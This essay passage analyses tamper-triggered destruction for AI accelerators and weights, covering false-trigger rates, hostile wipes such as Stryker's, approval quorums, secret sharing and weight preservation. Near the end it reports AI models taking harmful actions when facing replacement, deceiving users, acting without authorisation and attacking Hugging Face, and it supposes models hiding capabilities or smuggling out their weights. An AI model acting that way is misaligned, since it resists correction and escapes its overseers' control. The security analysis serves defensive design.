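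If an accelerator costs $30,000 to replace, the threshold is about $3 million. Model weights can easily be worth more than that, since GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. An attack that only frees one accelerator from a usage limit is worth roughly the price of one accelerator, far below the threshold. Disablement under an agreement therefore makes sense only against large-scale cheating. If a state opened 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, there would be about 9,900 genuine triggers and fewer than 100 false ones, so about 99% would be genuine.

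If the enclosures deter everyone from trying to open them, every trigger will be false, even though the mechanism is serving its purpose.

The same arithmetic can help a designer choose a threshold. The table below also uses invented rates. Each step up in sensitivity cuts missed attacks by 90% and multiplies false triggers by ten.

| Sensitivity | Attacks detected | False triggers a year | How costly an attack must be for the mechanism to pay | How costly an attack must be to justify the step up |
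|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10 | 11 × *D* | – |
| Medium | 99% | 100 | 101 × *D* | 1,000 × *D* |
| High | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,001 × *D* | 100,000 × *D* |

The last column matters most to an owner who can choose the setting. Going from medium to high sensitivity destroys 900 more accelerators a year and stops only 0.009 more attacks. At $30,000 an accelerator, that is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs at least $3 billion. Owners who looked only at the fourth column would put that threshold at $30 million and set the sensitivity too high.

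Larger enclosures make losses from false triggers less frequent but larger. Suppose the company seals its accelerators in racks of 72 and each rack has the same 0.1% chance of a false trigger. With about 1,389 racks, it would expect 1.4 false triggers a year. The expected loss is still 100 accelerators, but each false trigger destroys about $2.2 million in hardware instead of $30,000. With individual enclosures, the company would lose between 80 and 120 accelerators in most years. With sealed racks, it would lose none in about one year out of four, and at least 288 in about one year out of 20.

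Assuming the same false-trigger rate for both sizes understates the rack's risk, because a rack has more surface to monitor and probably more sensors. If each accelerator in a rack added as much risk as an individual enclosure has, about 7% of racks would trigger falsely each year, and the company would lose nearly 7,000 accelerators.

The calculation also assumes that false triggers are independent, but a failed cooling system can overheat a whole hall, and a faulty software update can reach every machine overnight. A company could go years with hardly any false triggers and then lose thousands of accelerators in an hour. Staggering updates and using different thresholds in different halls would limit the damage.

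### Requiring sensors to agree

A designer can require two sensors to detect an attack before the device destroys anything. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of attacks and has a 0.1% chance per year of a false alarm, and that their errors are unrelated. For the same fleet of 100,000, the results would be:

| Rule for destruction | Attacks missed | False triggers a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 100 |
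| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 200 |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | Almost none |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | Almost none |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree would greatly reduce losses from false alarms, but it wouldn't eliminate them, because real sensors don't fail independently. If 5% of false alarms come from causes that affect all the sensors, such as a power surge, the operator would still lose five accelerators a year, down from 100.

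Missed attacks are the bigger difficulty, because an intruder chooses the method. Someone who drills through a mesh may not change the temperature, so a rule that requires both the mesh and the temperature sensor to fire would miss the drilling. Requiring agreement works only for sensors that react to the same kind of intrusion in different ways, which means buying and fitting at least two sensors for each kind. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests the opposite rule, in which any one sensor can trigger the response. This protects better against a skilled intruder but produces the most false triggers.

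### Locking before erasing

A graded response reduces the damage from false triggers without making the sensors less sensitive. Thales' *Security in Operation* describes one in the current Luna modules. Mildly abnormal temperature or voltage produces only a warning, which clears once conditions return to normal. A more serious event locks the module by default, but owners who want more protection can set the module to erase its keys in that case. A flat or missing battery erases the keys regardless of this setting.

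An AI server could respond to tampering in more stages than an HSM. At the first sign of possible tampering, it could stop work and clear the readable weights from its accelerators' memory. If an encrypted copy and its key were safe elsewhere, a false trigger would only interrupt work until the weights were reloaded. The server could erase its own keys when a sensor detected a breach of the inner enclosure, and burn out its accelerators only if an agreement required it and the evidence of tampering was very strong.

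In the fleet example, suppose a technician can clear a lock for $500. A hundred mistaken locks would cost $50,000 a year, compared with $3 million for a hundred burnt-out accelerators. The company could even choose high sensitivity, because 1,000 mistaken locks would cost only $500,000.

A locked device still contains its secrets, so its sensors and battery must keep working to let it move to the next stage by itself if the intrusion continues.

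### Waiting for a person

Asking a person to confirm an attack would prevent many false triggers if the person had information the sensor lacked. For example, a guard could check a camera and see a technician with a work order. The officials on the Electron flight had no extra information when the data stopped, so they followed their procedure and destroyed a healthy rocket.

Confirmation works only if the person can decide, and the device can finish erasing, before the intruder reaches the secret. If a guard needs two minutes to check a camera and the server needs ten seconds to clear its memory, the walls and locks have to hold for at least 130 seconds after the alarm. A sensor on the building's outer door might give that much warning. A mesh a few millimetres from the chip would not, because an intruder who has cut it may need only seconds to reach the circuits. An HSM can erase its keys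 in under a millisecond, but if it had to wait two minutes for approval, the intruder could reach them first.

The designer also has to decide what the device does if nobody answers. If it erases its keys after two minutes of silence, a telephone fault can cause a false trigger, but if it keeps them, an intruder can prevent erasure by keeping the guard from answering. People also get used to alarms. With 100 false alarms for each genuine one, a guard who had only seen false ones might dismiss a real attack. If guards dismissed 10% of genuine alarms, the proportion of attacks stopped would fall from 99% to about 89%.

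A delay therefore suits outer sensors and irreversible responses, such as burning out accelerators when a site is under threat but guards still control it. The innermost sensors have to act alone, so they need a narrow trigger and a response the owner can recover from.

### How rare is rare enough

Petrie and Aarne list "infrequent false positives" among their 25 design goals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, but they don't specify a rate. According to Ansari, the design was still unbuilt in April 2026, so there is no field rate either.

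Their rough guess is that a typical customer would accept 1% extra cost. If that is right and the customer keeps accelerators for four years, false triggers could destroy at most 0.25% of them a year, even if the enclosures were free. The 0.1% in the fleet example is 40% of that limit.

A company would have to run about 3,000 sealed accelerators for a year without a single false trigger to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1% a year. A year-long trial of 100 prototypes with no false triggers could rule out only rates above about 3%. At a 3% rate, a fleet of 100,000 would have 3,000 needless losses a year.

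The company could run such a trial with the destructive part disconnected, log each time the sensors would have triggered it, and investigate the cause. Luna modules already keep an alarm log that the owner can retrieve long after an event and send to Thales for analysis. Manufacturers with many modules in service may therefore have useful records of false alarms, and publishing them would give designers of AI hardware a better starting point than a guess. Even a year-long trial could miss the most damaging failures, such as a once-a-decade cooling breakdown that affects every enclosure in the building.

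## Destruction triggered by an adversary

A hostile trigger is destruction that an adversary causes on purpose to harm the owner. Anyone who can set off the destruction mechanism can do this without reading the weights or stealing anything. Destroying the weights to keep them from a thief also deprives the owner of them unless a backup exists.

An adversary can steal the authority to send the command to destroy, for example by taking over an administrator's account. They can also go to the device and set off its sensors until it responds as it would to a theft. The person, company or government that lawfully controls the trigger can also misuse it, or use it under threat.

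A stolen destruct command is usually the most dangerous, because one person can send it to thousands of devices at once. Setting off a sensor normally requires physical access to the device, and anyone with that access can already destroy an accelerator by hand. The sensor makes sabotage much worse only if it protects something worth more than the hardware, such as the sole copy of a key, or if it controls a whole rack. Repeatedly setting off sensors can also do harm without destroying much, because an owner tired of alarms may make the sensors less sensitive, which would help a later thief.

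### Mat Honan's phone, tablet and laptop

On 3 August 2012, intruders used Apple's remote wipe to erase the iPhone, iPad and MacBook of Mat Honan, a journalist at Wired. *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (Honan, 2012) explains how they got a temporary password from Apple's support staff by giving personal details that were easy to find. The intruders wanted his three-character Twitter name and wiped the laptop to stop him from getting back into his accounts.

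The intruders ordered the three wipes at 5:00, 5:01 and 5:05 p.m. Honan at first thought a software fault had blanked his phone, and he called Apple at 5:10, after the last command had been sent.

Honan's phone backed itself up every night, but his MacBook had no regular backup. It held more than a year of photographs, covering his daughter's entire life, and documents he had stored nowhere else. The intruders also deleted his Google account, which contained eight years of messages. DriveSavers, a data recovery company, later salvaged his most precious data, according to VentureBeat. The wipe would therefore have been weak protection against a thief with access to a similar laboratory.

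Apple let anyone reverse the wipe of a Mac by entering a four-digit PIN that whoever ordered the wipe had chosen. Because the intruders had ordered this one, Honan was prompted for a PIN he didn't know. This safeguard helps an owner who wipes the wrong laptop, but not one whose account has been stolen. Honan wanted Apple to set up a second proof of identity when a customer first turned the feature on. Nobody could then order a wipe with only a password, and the real owner might be able to stop one in progress.

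Apple said its staff had not fully followed its own policies. Honan replied that Apple's support staff had told him twice that those few details were all anyone needed. Either way, the intruders gained control of the erasure through a telephone help desk, which few people would think of as part of the erasure mechanism.

Honan also regretted turning on the remote-wipe feature for his laptop at all. A friend had pointed out that people often lose phones, whereas an intruder is more likely to reach a computer over the internet than in person. Similarly, a remote wipe may add more risk than it removes for an AI developer's server in a guarded building, if someone is more likely to steal an administrator's account than to storm the site.

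### The mass wipe at Stryker

In March 2026, attackers did something similar to Stryker, a Michigan medical technology firm that managed its employees' devices through Intune, a Microsoft cloud service. According to a source familiar with the attack, quoted in a BleepingComputer report carried by Fixed Intel, the attackers took over an administrator's account, created another with the highest privileges, and used Intune's ordinary wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC on 11 March (1 to 4 a.m. in Michigan). Some employees had enrolled their own devices and lost personal data.

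The figure of 80,000 comes from one unnamed person. The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators found no sign that they had taken any data. Cybersecurity Dive and SecurityWeek both put the number of wiped devices only in the thousands.

The effects on the business are better documented. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reports that many employees could not work on the day of the attack and went home. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals rescheduled some operations because patient-specific implants would arrive late.

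Stryker's *2026 First Quarter Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to investors, states that by 11 May the company was fully operational across its manufacturing network and had restored its ordering and distribution systems. Restoring these systems did not recover any photographs that employees had stored only on enrolled phones. Stryker judged the effect on its operations to be material. Higher manufacturing and supply costs, which it attributed mainly to idle production, reduced its gross margin by two percentage points, or about $120 million on quarterly sales of $6.02 billion.

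A group calling itself Handala claimed the attack as retaliation. The US Justice Department seized the website where the claim appeared and said Iran's intelligence ministry had used it. The department did not name the victim, but the date and description it gave match the attack on Stryker.

The department called the incident a "destructive malware attack". Stryker at first reported no malware, then said investigators had found a malicious file that helped the attackers hide their activity and could not spread. If the attackers used the Intune command as reported, they didn't need destructive software to wipe the devices, because the company's own management system could already do it. An intruder with that much access could have done serious damage in other ways, but the wipe command did it faster and also affected people's personal devices.

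Stryker's medical products kept working because they did not depend on the company's internal Microsoft systems. An AI developer could likewise make sure that the people who manage its office laptops have no authority over the machines that hold its weights.

A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to limit each administrator's permissions and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices or changing administrators' roles. If role changes did not need approval, an intruder who could create administrators might create the second approver.

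### Misuse by the lawful holder

Password security does not protect a company from a dishonest employee. In 2023, an engineer at the industrial gas supplier Messer North America locked the company's administrators out of its network. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reports that the attack came with a demand for $750,000 and that records described plans to target thousands of computers. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. The attack was a lockout rather than a wipe, but someone who controlled a destruction trigger could make the same kind of demand without using the trigger.

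A government may be able to order a company under its jurisdiction to send the destruction command and keep the order secret, without having to break in or bribe anyone. A foreign customer would therefore have to trust the supplier, the supplier's current government and every later government for as long as the hardware was in use. A government could also use a trigger installed to enforce a safety agreement as leverage in a trade dispute.

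### Nvidia's dispute with China

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 AI chips contained hidden access points. The summons came after the United States had lifted export restrictions on the chip (Kicevski, *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that the chips contained hidden access points. Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

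The summons and Nvidia's denial are documented, but a hidden switch in the H20 is only an allegation. A suspicious buyer cannot verify the denial, because it has no way to check every transistor in a working chip. Even if the allegation is false, a government that fears a switch may tell its companies to buy other chips.

Some people in Washington wanted controls in chips. US export rules rely on officials being able to find out who uses a chip after its sale and whether someone has diverted it through another country. Ansari observes that the rules give officials no way to do this, and he sees hardware controls as a way to fill the gap. A control that only reported a chip's location would fill it without disabling anything. However, a buyer who cannot inspect the chip may not believe that the control can only report.

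### The case against any trigger

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which set out Reber's denial, also argues that nobody should build such controls: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The company had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

Nvidia mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system, but anyone who gains control of a universal switch can disable everything at once. Nvidia also describes a switch wired into a chip as a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. A company can fix faulty software with an update but may have to replace faulty hardware.

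In the earlier example of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, false triggers cost the owner $3 million a year. A single malicious command that reached the entire fleet would destroy $3 billion of hardware, as much as a thousand years of false triggers. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack each year would double the owner's expected losses.

Nvidia points out that its chips are also in medical scanners and systems that track aircraft by radar, where a sudden shutdown could endanger patients or passengers as well as cause financial losses. Lawmakers could avoid much of this danger by limiting any requirement to the largest data-centre accelerators, although hospitals may increasingly depend on those too.

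Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Clipper is good evidence that a government can badly misjudge the security of its own access system, but weaker evidence about tamper response, because a sensor that erases a key doesn't let anyone read the data.

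The company rejects the comparison with remote wipe on phones, which it calls an optional software feature under the user's control. Honan and Stryker had both accepted remote wiping, and intruders still used it against them, so the user's consent does not make a trigger secure. But owners can decide whether the protection of an optional feature is worth the risk, and turn it off if they change their minds, which they could not do with a mandatory hardware switch.

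Nvidia's objections are strongest against a secret or remote switch that a government or manufacturer can use without the owner's consent. They apply much less when a bank knowingly buys a hardware security module that erases its keys when someone cuts it open.

### Requiring several approvals

Supporters of on-chip controls have tried to design them so that no single party could abuse them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each chip's security processor accept new rules only if a quorum has signed them. In this kind of scheme, called *k*-of-*n*, each of *n* parties holds its own signing key, and the device carries out an order only after at least *k* of them have signed it. An owner could apply the same scheme to a command that erases keys.

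The table below shows the effect for five signers, using invented figures. Each signer has a 2% chance per year of losing control of their key to an adversary, and a 10% chance of being unreachable or refusing when a legitimate order is needed. The last column assumes that all five do answer, after 5, 10, 20, 60 and 240 minutes.

| Approvals required | Chance per year that an adversary controls enough keys | Chance that a legitimate order fails | Wait for a legitimate order |
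|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% | 5 minutes |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 10 minutes |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% | 20 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | Less than 0.0001% | 8% | 1 hour |
| 5 of 5 | Practically zero | 41% | 4 hours |

Requiring three approvals instead of one makes a hostile order more than a thousand times less likely, but it quadruples the wait for a legitimate one. If walls and guards can hold off an armed group for ten minutes, even two approvals take too long to leave time for erasure. Requiring three of five approvals would be sensible for retiring a model or disabling hardware in an orderly way, but too slow for a site under attack.

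The owner could let any one signer order a reversible lock immediately but require three signers to order erasure. A thief would then face a locked machine while the signers decided whether to erase it. However, an adversary with one stolen key could lock every machine, causing an outage but not a permanent loss.

The table's second column is reliable only if the adversary has to obtain each key separately. One break-in may be enough if all five signers log in through the same service, as may one secret order if they are all subject to the same government. A panel of five American companies would therefore do little to reassure China. Petrie and colleagues suggest drawing the signers from an international process meant to allow only rules that international security requires.

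Including rivals among the signers creates the opposite problem, because they can block a legitimate order by withholding their signatures. Under a three-of-five rule, any three members can do this, and under a five-of-five rule, any one member can.

### Removing the outside command

If only a sensor inside the enclosure can start the destruction, as Petrie and colleagues want for AI chips, there is no command for an adversary to steal. The adversary would have to go from device to device, and guards would have a good chance of noticing. At one minute each, triggering 80,000 devices would take one person about 167 eight-hour days, compared with three hours for the reported wipe at Stryker.

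Local triggers give less protection if many devices react to a condition they share, such as the temperature of a hall. A graded response would help if shared conditions only locked the devices. Local triggers also do not solve the problem of the trusted technician, and the owner can no longer remotely erase a site that is about to be captured.

Outsiders could still disable a chip that accepts no destruction command. If chips had to install regular updates to keep working, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, whoever signed the updates could halt every chip by no longer signing them. The chips would work again once an update arrived, but a company that could not use its accelerators for months might suffer almost as much as if someone had destroyed them.

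### Published designs and a minimum rule set

Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design partly because much of what buyers fear is secrecy. Owners could compile the updates from the published code themselves, so they would know what they were installing. The chip would send out no information without the owner's permission and review, and it could probably run on a network with no outside connection. On such a network, an attacker who had stolen enough signing keys would still need a way to get a malicious update into the building.

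Publishing a chip's design helps experts find flaws in it, but does not prove that the factory followed the design. Petrie and colleagues would rely on monitoring the supply chain, for example through random inspections. They believe this could be feasible but did not work out the details. Publication also gives attackers the same information as auditors, so the mechanism has to remain secure even when everyone knows how it works.

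Because governments might impose ever harsher rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that every chip should permanently accept a return to one approved version of its software. This version would enforce only a basic rule, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. An owner who found a new rule unacceptable, or who stopped receiving updates, could go back to this version and keep operating.

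The guarantee would be valuable to a hospital that runs a small model on a few accelerators, but much less so to a developer that needs tens of thousands of them to train a new model, because the basic rule might forbid training at that scale. The signers would still have considerable power over such a developer.

A permanent right to return to old software also causes a security problem. If researchers found a serious flaw in the guaranteed version, a chip's owner could always reinstall that version and exploit the flaw, even after later updates had fixed it. Letting the signers withdraw the version in such an emergency would make the guarantee depend on their good faith again. The minimum rule set protects only chips that still work, since new software can't repair an accelerator after a saboteur has made it burn out its own circuits.

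## What can be recovered after destruction

A hostile or false trigger does lasting harm only if the owner cannot restore what the device destroyed. New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, tells government bodies that hardware security modules (HSMs) involve a trade-off between security and availability. According to its *Hardware Security Modules* (2025), "an effective tamper response essentially renders the HSM unusable". To keep working after that, the owner needs another copy of the keys.

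That copy gives a thief a second target. If a bank buys a module with a mesh and sensors but keeps a readable copy of its keys on a smartcard in a drawer, a thief can take the smartcard instead of attacking the module. Making the backup erase itself too would protect it from the thief, but a flat battery or a cold night could then destroy it as well as the original.

### The internet's root signing key

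The operator of the internet's root signing key has published its backup arrangements in unusual detail. When someone types the name of a website, the Domain Name System looks up its numerical address, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answer. The signatures form a chain that starts with one root key. A thief with that key could forge answers, and if the operator lost the key, the existing signatures would eventually expire and computers that check them would reject genuine answers.

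The operator of the root zone key-signing key (KSK) works under contract to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, and keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at guarded facilities. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the operator to back up each new key as encrypted copies on two smartcards or backup HSMs for each facility. Staff seal these in numbered bags and put them in the same safe as the working HSM. Someone who opened the safe could not read the backup without a separate wrapping key.

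The operator splits the wrapping key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The share holders come from separate organisations and are not affiliated with the operator, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Routine signing requires only three of seven officers to activate the HSM. The higher number for recovery makes sense because people who rebuilt the wrapping key could decrypt a stolen backup anywhere, while the officers can use the root key only inside a guarded facility.

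A backup can also fail unnoticed, so everyone who holds a share must prove once a year that they still have it. The operator cannot start using a new root key until copies have reached every active facility. If the operator loses track of a copy in transit, even briefly, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the failure of every HSM. If a backup and enough share holders are available, staff rebuild the old key in another HSM and film the process. Otherwise, they generate and publish a replacement.

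A replacement key takes time to spread. According to ICANN, the software that looks up addresses must observe a new key for 30 days before it trusts the key automatically. In the latest planned change, the operator published the new key in January 2025 and began signing with it 21 months later. More than 95% of the systems that reported their status had recognised the key before the switch. Even so, ICANN received reports that the change had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. An emergency replacement would have no such preparation period, so it would probably cause much more disruption.

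ICANN explains that the operator needed the new key because it was moving to new HSMs. An AI developer whose backups depend on one manufacturer's modules could face a similar problem. The developer should encrypt its weights under a new key while the old modules still work, because it cannot quickly generate replacement weights.

### How secret sharing works

The root key's operator uses secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the operator simply cut the key into seven pieces, losing any one of them would make the key unusable.

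The simplest version works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The line reaches 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three, and those three points are the shares. Someone with the first two points can see that the line rises by 3 per step and follow it back to 7. Someone with only one point learns nothing, because a line through that point could have started anywhere. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, to make this exactly true. For a higher threshold, the owner replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine.

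To compare the options, suppose the owner has a 1% chance of losing each stored item, a thief has a 1% chance of copying it, and all these events are independent.

| What the owner stores | Chance of losing the key for good | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 1% |
| Three full copies | One in a million | 2.97% |
| Three shares, all needed | 2.97% | One in a million |
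| Three shares, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Seven shares, any five needed | 0.003% | Two in a billion |

If each copy of a key independently has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, an owner with three full copies has a 0.01³, or 0.0001%, chance of losing all of them. But a thief needs only one copy, and the chance of stealing at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If the key is instead split into three shares with the same risks, and any two can recover it, the owner loses the key only by losing at least two shares, and a thief gets it only by stealing at least two. The chance of each is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is about 34 times smaller than with a single copy.

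In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held a share of the decryption key. Decryption required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee irretrievably lost their share, so nobody could decrypt the result. The association decided to rerun the election requiring only two of the three shares, so that losing one would not prevent decryption, although two dishonest trustees could then collude.

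### Failures that happen together

The figures in the table are far too optimistic if one event can affect several shares. A fire can destroy two shares in the same building, and one dishonest administrator may have access to all the safes. Erasure orders have a similar weakness, since one government might control several of the signers. If the computer that generates the shares has already leaked the key, storing the shares carefully won't protect it.

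A flaw in a product can also defeat several locks at once. IBTimes UK's *$1.6M Bitcoin Gone in Seven Minutes Despite Being Stored Offline* (2026) describes a Canadian entrepreneur who used safes and safety deposit boxes to protect his bitcoin. Thieves took it by exploiting a flaw in his hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to digital money, so more safes would not have helped.

Suppose a two-of-three scheme also has a 0.1% chance of a shared failure that destroys every share. The total risk of loss rises from 0.03% to 0.13%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the shared failure. Adding shares would barely reduce that risk. The owner would reduce it more by keeping the shares in different buildings, on different makes of equipment, and with holders who answer to different employers.

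Independence is also a much better assumption for accidents than for theft. A fire in one city doesn't make a fire in another more likely, but a thief who has stolen one share knows what it is for and will look for the next.

### Apple's backup service and a forgotten password

Apple designed one of its backup services so that even its own staff cannot override it. An iCloud keychain holds a user's passwords, and HSMs at Apple guard an escrow record that helps the user restore the keychain. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* explains that the user has ten attempts to enter a security code. After several wrong codes, the service locks the record until the user calls Apple Support. After the tenth wrong code, the HSMs destroy the record and the keychain is "lost forever".

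Anyone with the HSMs' administrative cards could have changed the firmware to allow unlimited guesses, so Apple destroyed the cards in a blender, according to CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (2016). The article doubts the alternative of keeping one copy in the safe of Apple's chief executive and another in the FBI director's. Any surviving copy could have been stolen or demanded.

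If someone tries to alter the firmware or reach the private key, the HSMs delete that key, and every record they protect becomes useless. Apple would then notify the affected users, who could enrol again. Most would lose very little, because their passwords would still be on their phones, but a user who had just lost their only phone could lose their passwords as well.

The programmer Stefan Thomas received 7,002 bitcoins in 2011 for making an educational video and misplaced the paper with his password later that year, according to Blockworks' *Crypto security firm offers to recover ex-Ripple CTO's bitcoin fortune*. The keys to the bitcoins are on an IronKey, an encrypted USB drive that permanently erases itself after ten wrong passwords, and Thomas had reportedly entered eight. The coins are worth about $357 million at the price of just under $51,000 per bitcoin given in IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin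 Dives Below $51,000 After NSA Encryption Warning* (2026).

The drive's manufacturer could not unlock it either, according to TechRadar's *IronKey maker couldn't liberate this locked $260m Bitcoin wallet*. GetUSB.info (2023) notes that Thomas had not used a management service that could have made recovery possible. When he lost the paper, the coins were worth a tiny fraction of what they are now. People choose a backup based on what something is worth at the time, and they may not reconsider it as the value rises.

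In 2023, the recovery firm Unciphered announced in *Project* that it had repeatedly defeated the password protection on this type of drive. Thomas, the drive's owner, turned down the firm's help because he had informal agreements with other specialists, according to Protos' *Unciphered CEO still hopeful for chance to unlock $230M in bitcoin*. If Unciphered is right, the ten-attempt limit hindered Thomas more than it would have hindered a well-equipped thief.

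### Losing an accelerator, a key or a model

An AI developer that loses an accelerator to a false trigger has to buy another, at the $30,000 assumed in earlier examples. The expense is irritating, but the accelerator held nothing unique and the replacement will do the same work.

Restoring a lost key from a backup takes time. The root key's operator plans for up to 30 days' notice before a signing ceremony, which would be too long for a company with millions of customers. If each site had its own key, the other sites could keep serving customers while the people holding shares of the lost key gathered to restore it.

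Losing the only copy of a model is far more serious. GPT-4's reported training cost would buy 2,600 accelerators at that price. Retraining would also take weeks or months, and the new model, though similar, would probably behave somewhat differently. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests, and customers would have to check that their products still worked. No developer should set up automatic erasure for its only copy of a valuable model.

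The root key's arrangement suits weights well, because only the small key needs splitting. A developer could store three encrypted copies of the weights at different sites and split the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. With the same 1% chances as before, the risk of permanent loss is still about 0.03%. A thief now needs at least one encrypted copy and at least two shares, and the chance of getting both is 2.97% × 0.03%, or about one in 113,000. A determined thief would have better odds, for the reasons above, and might bypass the backup and steal the readable weights from a running server.

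### Reasons to keep old weights

The root key's operator must destroy retired keys and may not archive them. This rule is easy to accept because an old signing key is of no further use to its owner, but old weights can still be useful to customers and researchers.

Model weights are also evidence. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. In such a case, logs can show which commands a model sent. With the weights, investigators can also rerun the model in isolation, change one detail at a time, and see whether it still attacks. They could test a proposed fix in the same way. If the developer had erased the weights in alarm, investigators would have only the logs. A developer with something to hide could also erase the weights and present this as a precaution.

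A tamper response can also destroy evidence of the break-in if the logs are on the server that erases itself. The server should therefore send its logs to another machine as it writes them, or encrypt them under a key that the tamper response does not erase.

Developers can learn from models they never release. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 because the model had become more likely to deceive users and act without authorisation. Researchers who can compare such a model with its predecessor have a better chance of finding what went wrong in training.

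Anthropic has made a public promise to keep weights. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company undertakes to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public or deployed for significant internal use, at least for as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- In tests, some of its models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
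- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers still have a lot to learn from past models.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

The case for preserving weights for research is the strongest, because it needs no assumptions about how models feel or what they will do. Some evidence also supports the concern for users. Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back after loud complaints from customers. OpenAI could do this only because it still had the weights.

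The other two reasons are harder to assess. A promise to keep weights can calm a model only if the model knows about the promise and believes it. *Model weight preservation* welcomes the commitment as a precedent for model welfare but doubts that it helps models much directly. A stored model isn't running, so any benefit to it may depend on someone running it again.

Anthropic says that storing old models is cheap, but that the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. The commitment therefore doesn't mean that customers can keep using a retired model. It also doesn't cover a model that the company cancels before using it much, although an investigator might want to examine that model.

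### The case for erasing a dangerous model

Haggstrom accepts that Anthropic's reasons make a considerable case, but argues that it should not have made the promise. He imagines people discovering after a model's release that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Testing might miss this because a capable model might hide what it can do, and users have often found new abilities months after a release. If the developer kept the weights, someone might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out, so Haggstrom thinks keeping them could be unacceptably reckless.

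Anthropic could add an exception for such models, but this would weaken the promise for the models whose resistance to replacement would be most dangerous. Haggstrom rejects that concern altogether. In his view, if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed that AI.

A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested, as a compromise, that researchers study the dangerous model in an isolated, offline facility and delete it permanently after a set date. Whether this is wise depends on how secure the facility is. If a theft would cause $1 trillion of harm and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, which is hard to justify for research on a single model. If the chance is one in 113,000, the expected harm is about $9 million a year, and the research might well be worth that. But nobody can measure such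 small chances reliably, and the developer that wants to keep the model shouldn't be the only one estimating them.

Secret sharing would make the eventual deletion easier to carry out. If any two of three shares can rebuild the key and no other copy of the key exists, two holders can make every encrypted copy of the weights permanently unreadable by destroying their shares. They can do this even if the third holder refuses or the company's new managers have changed their minds.
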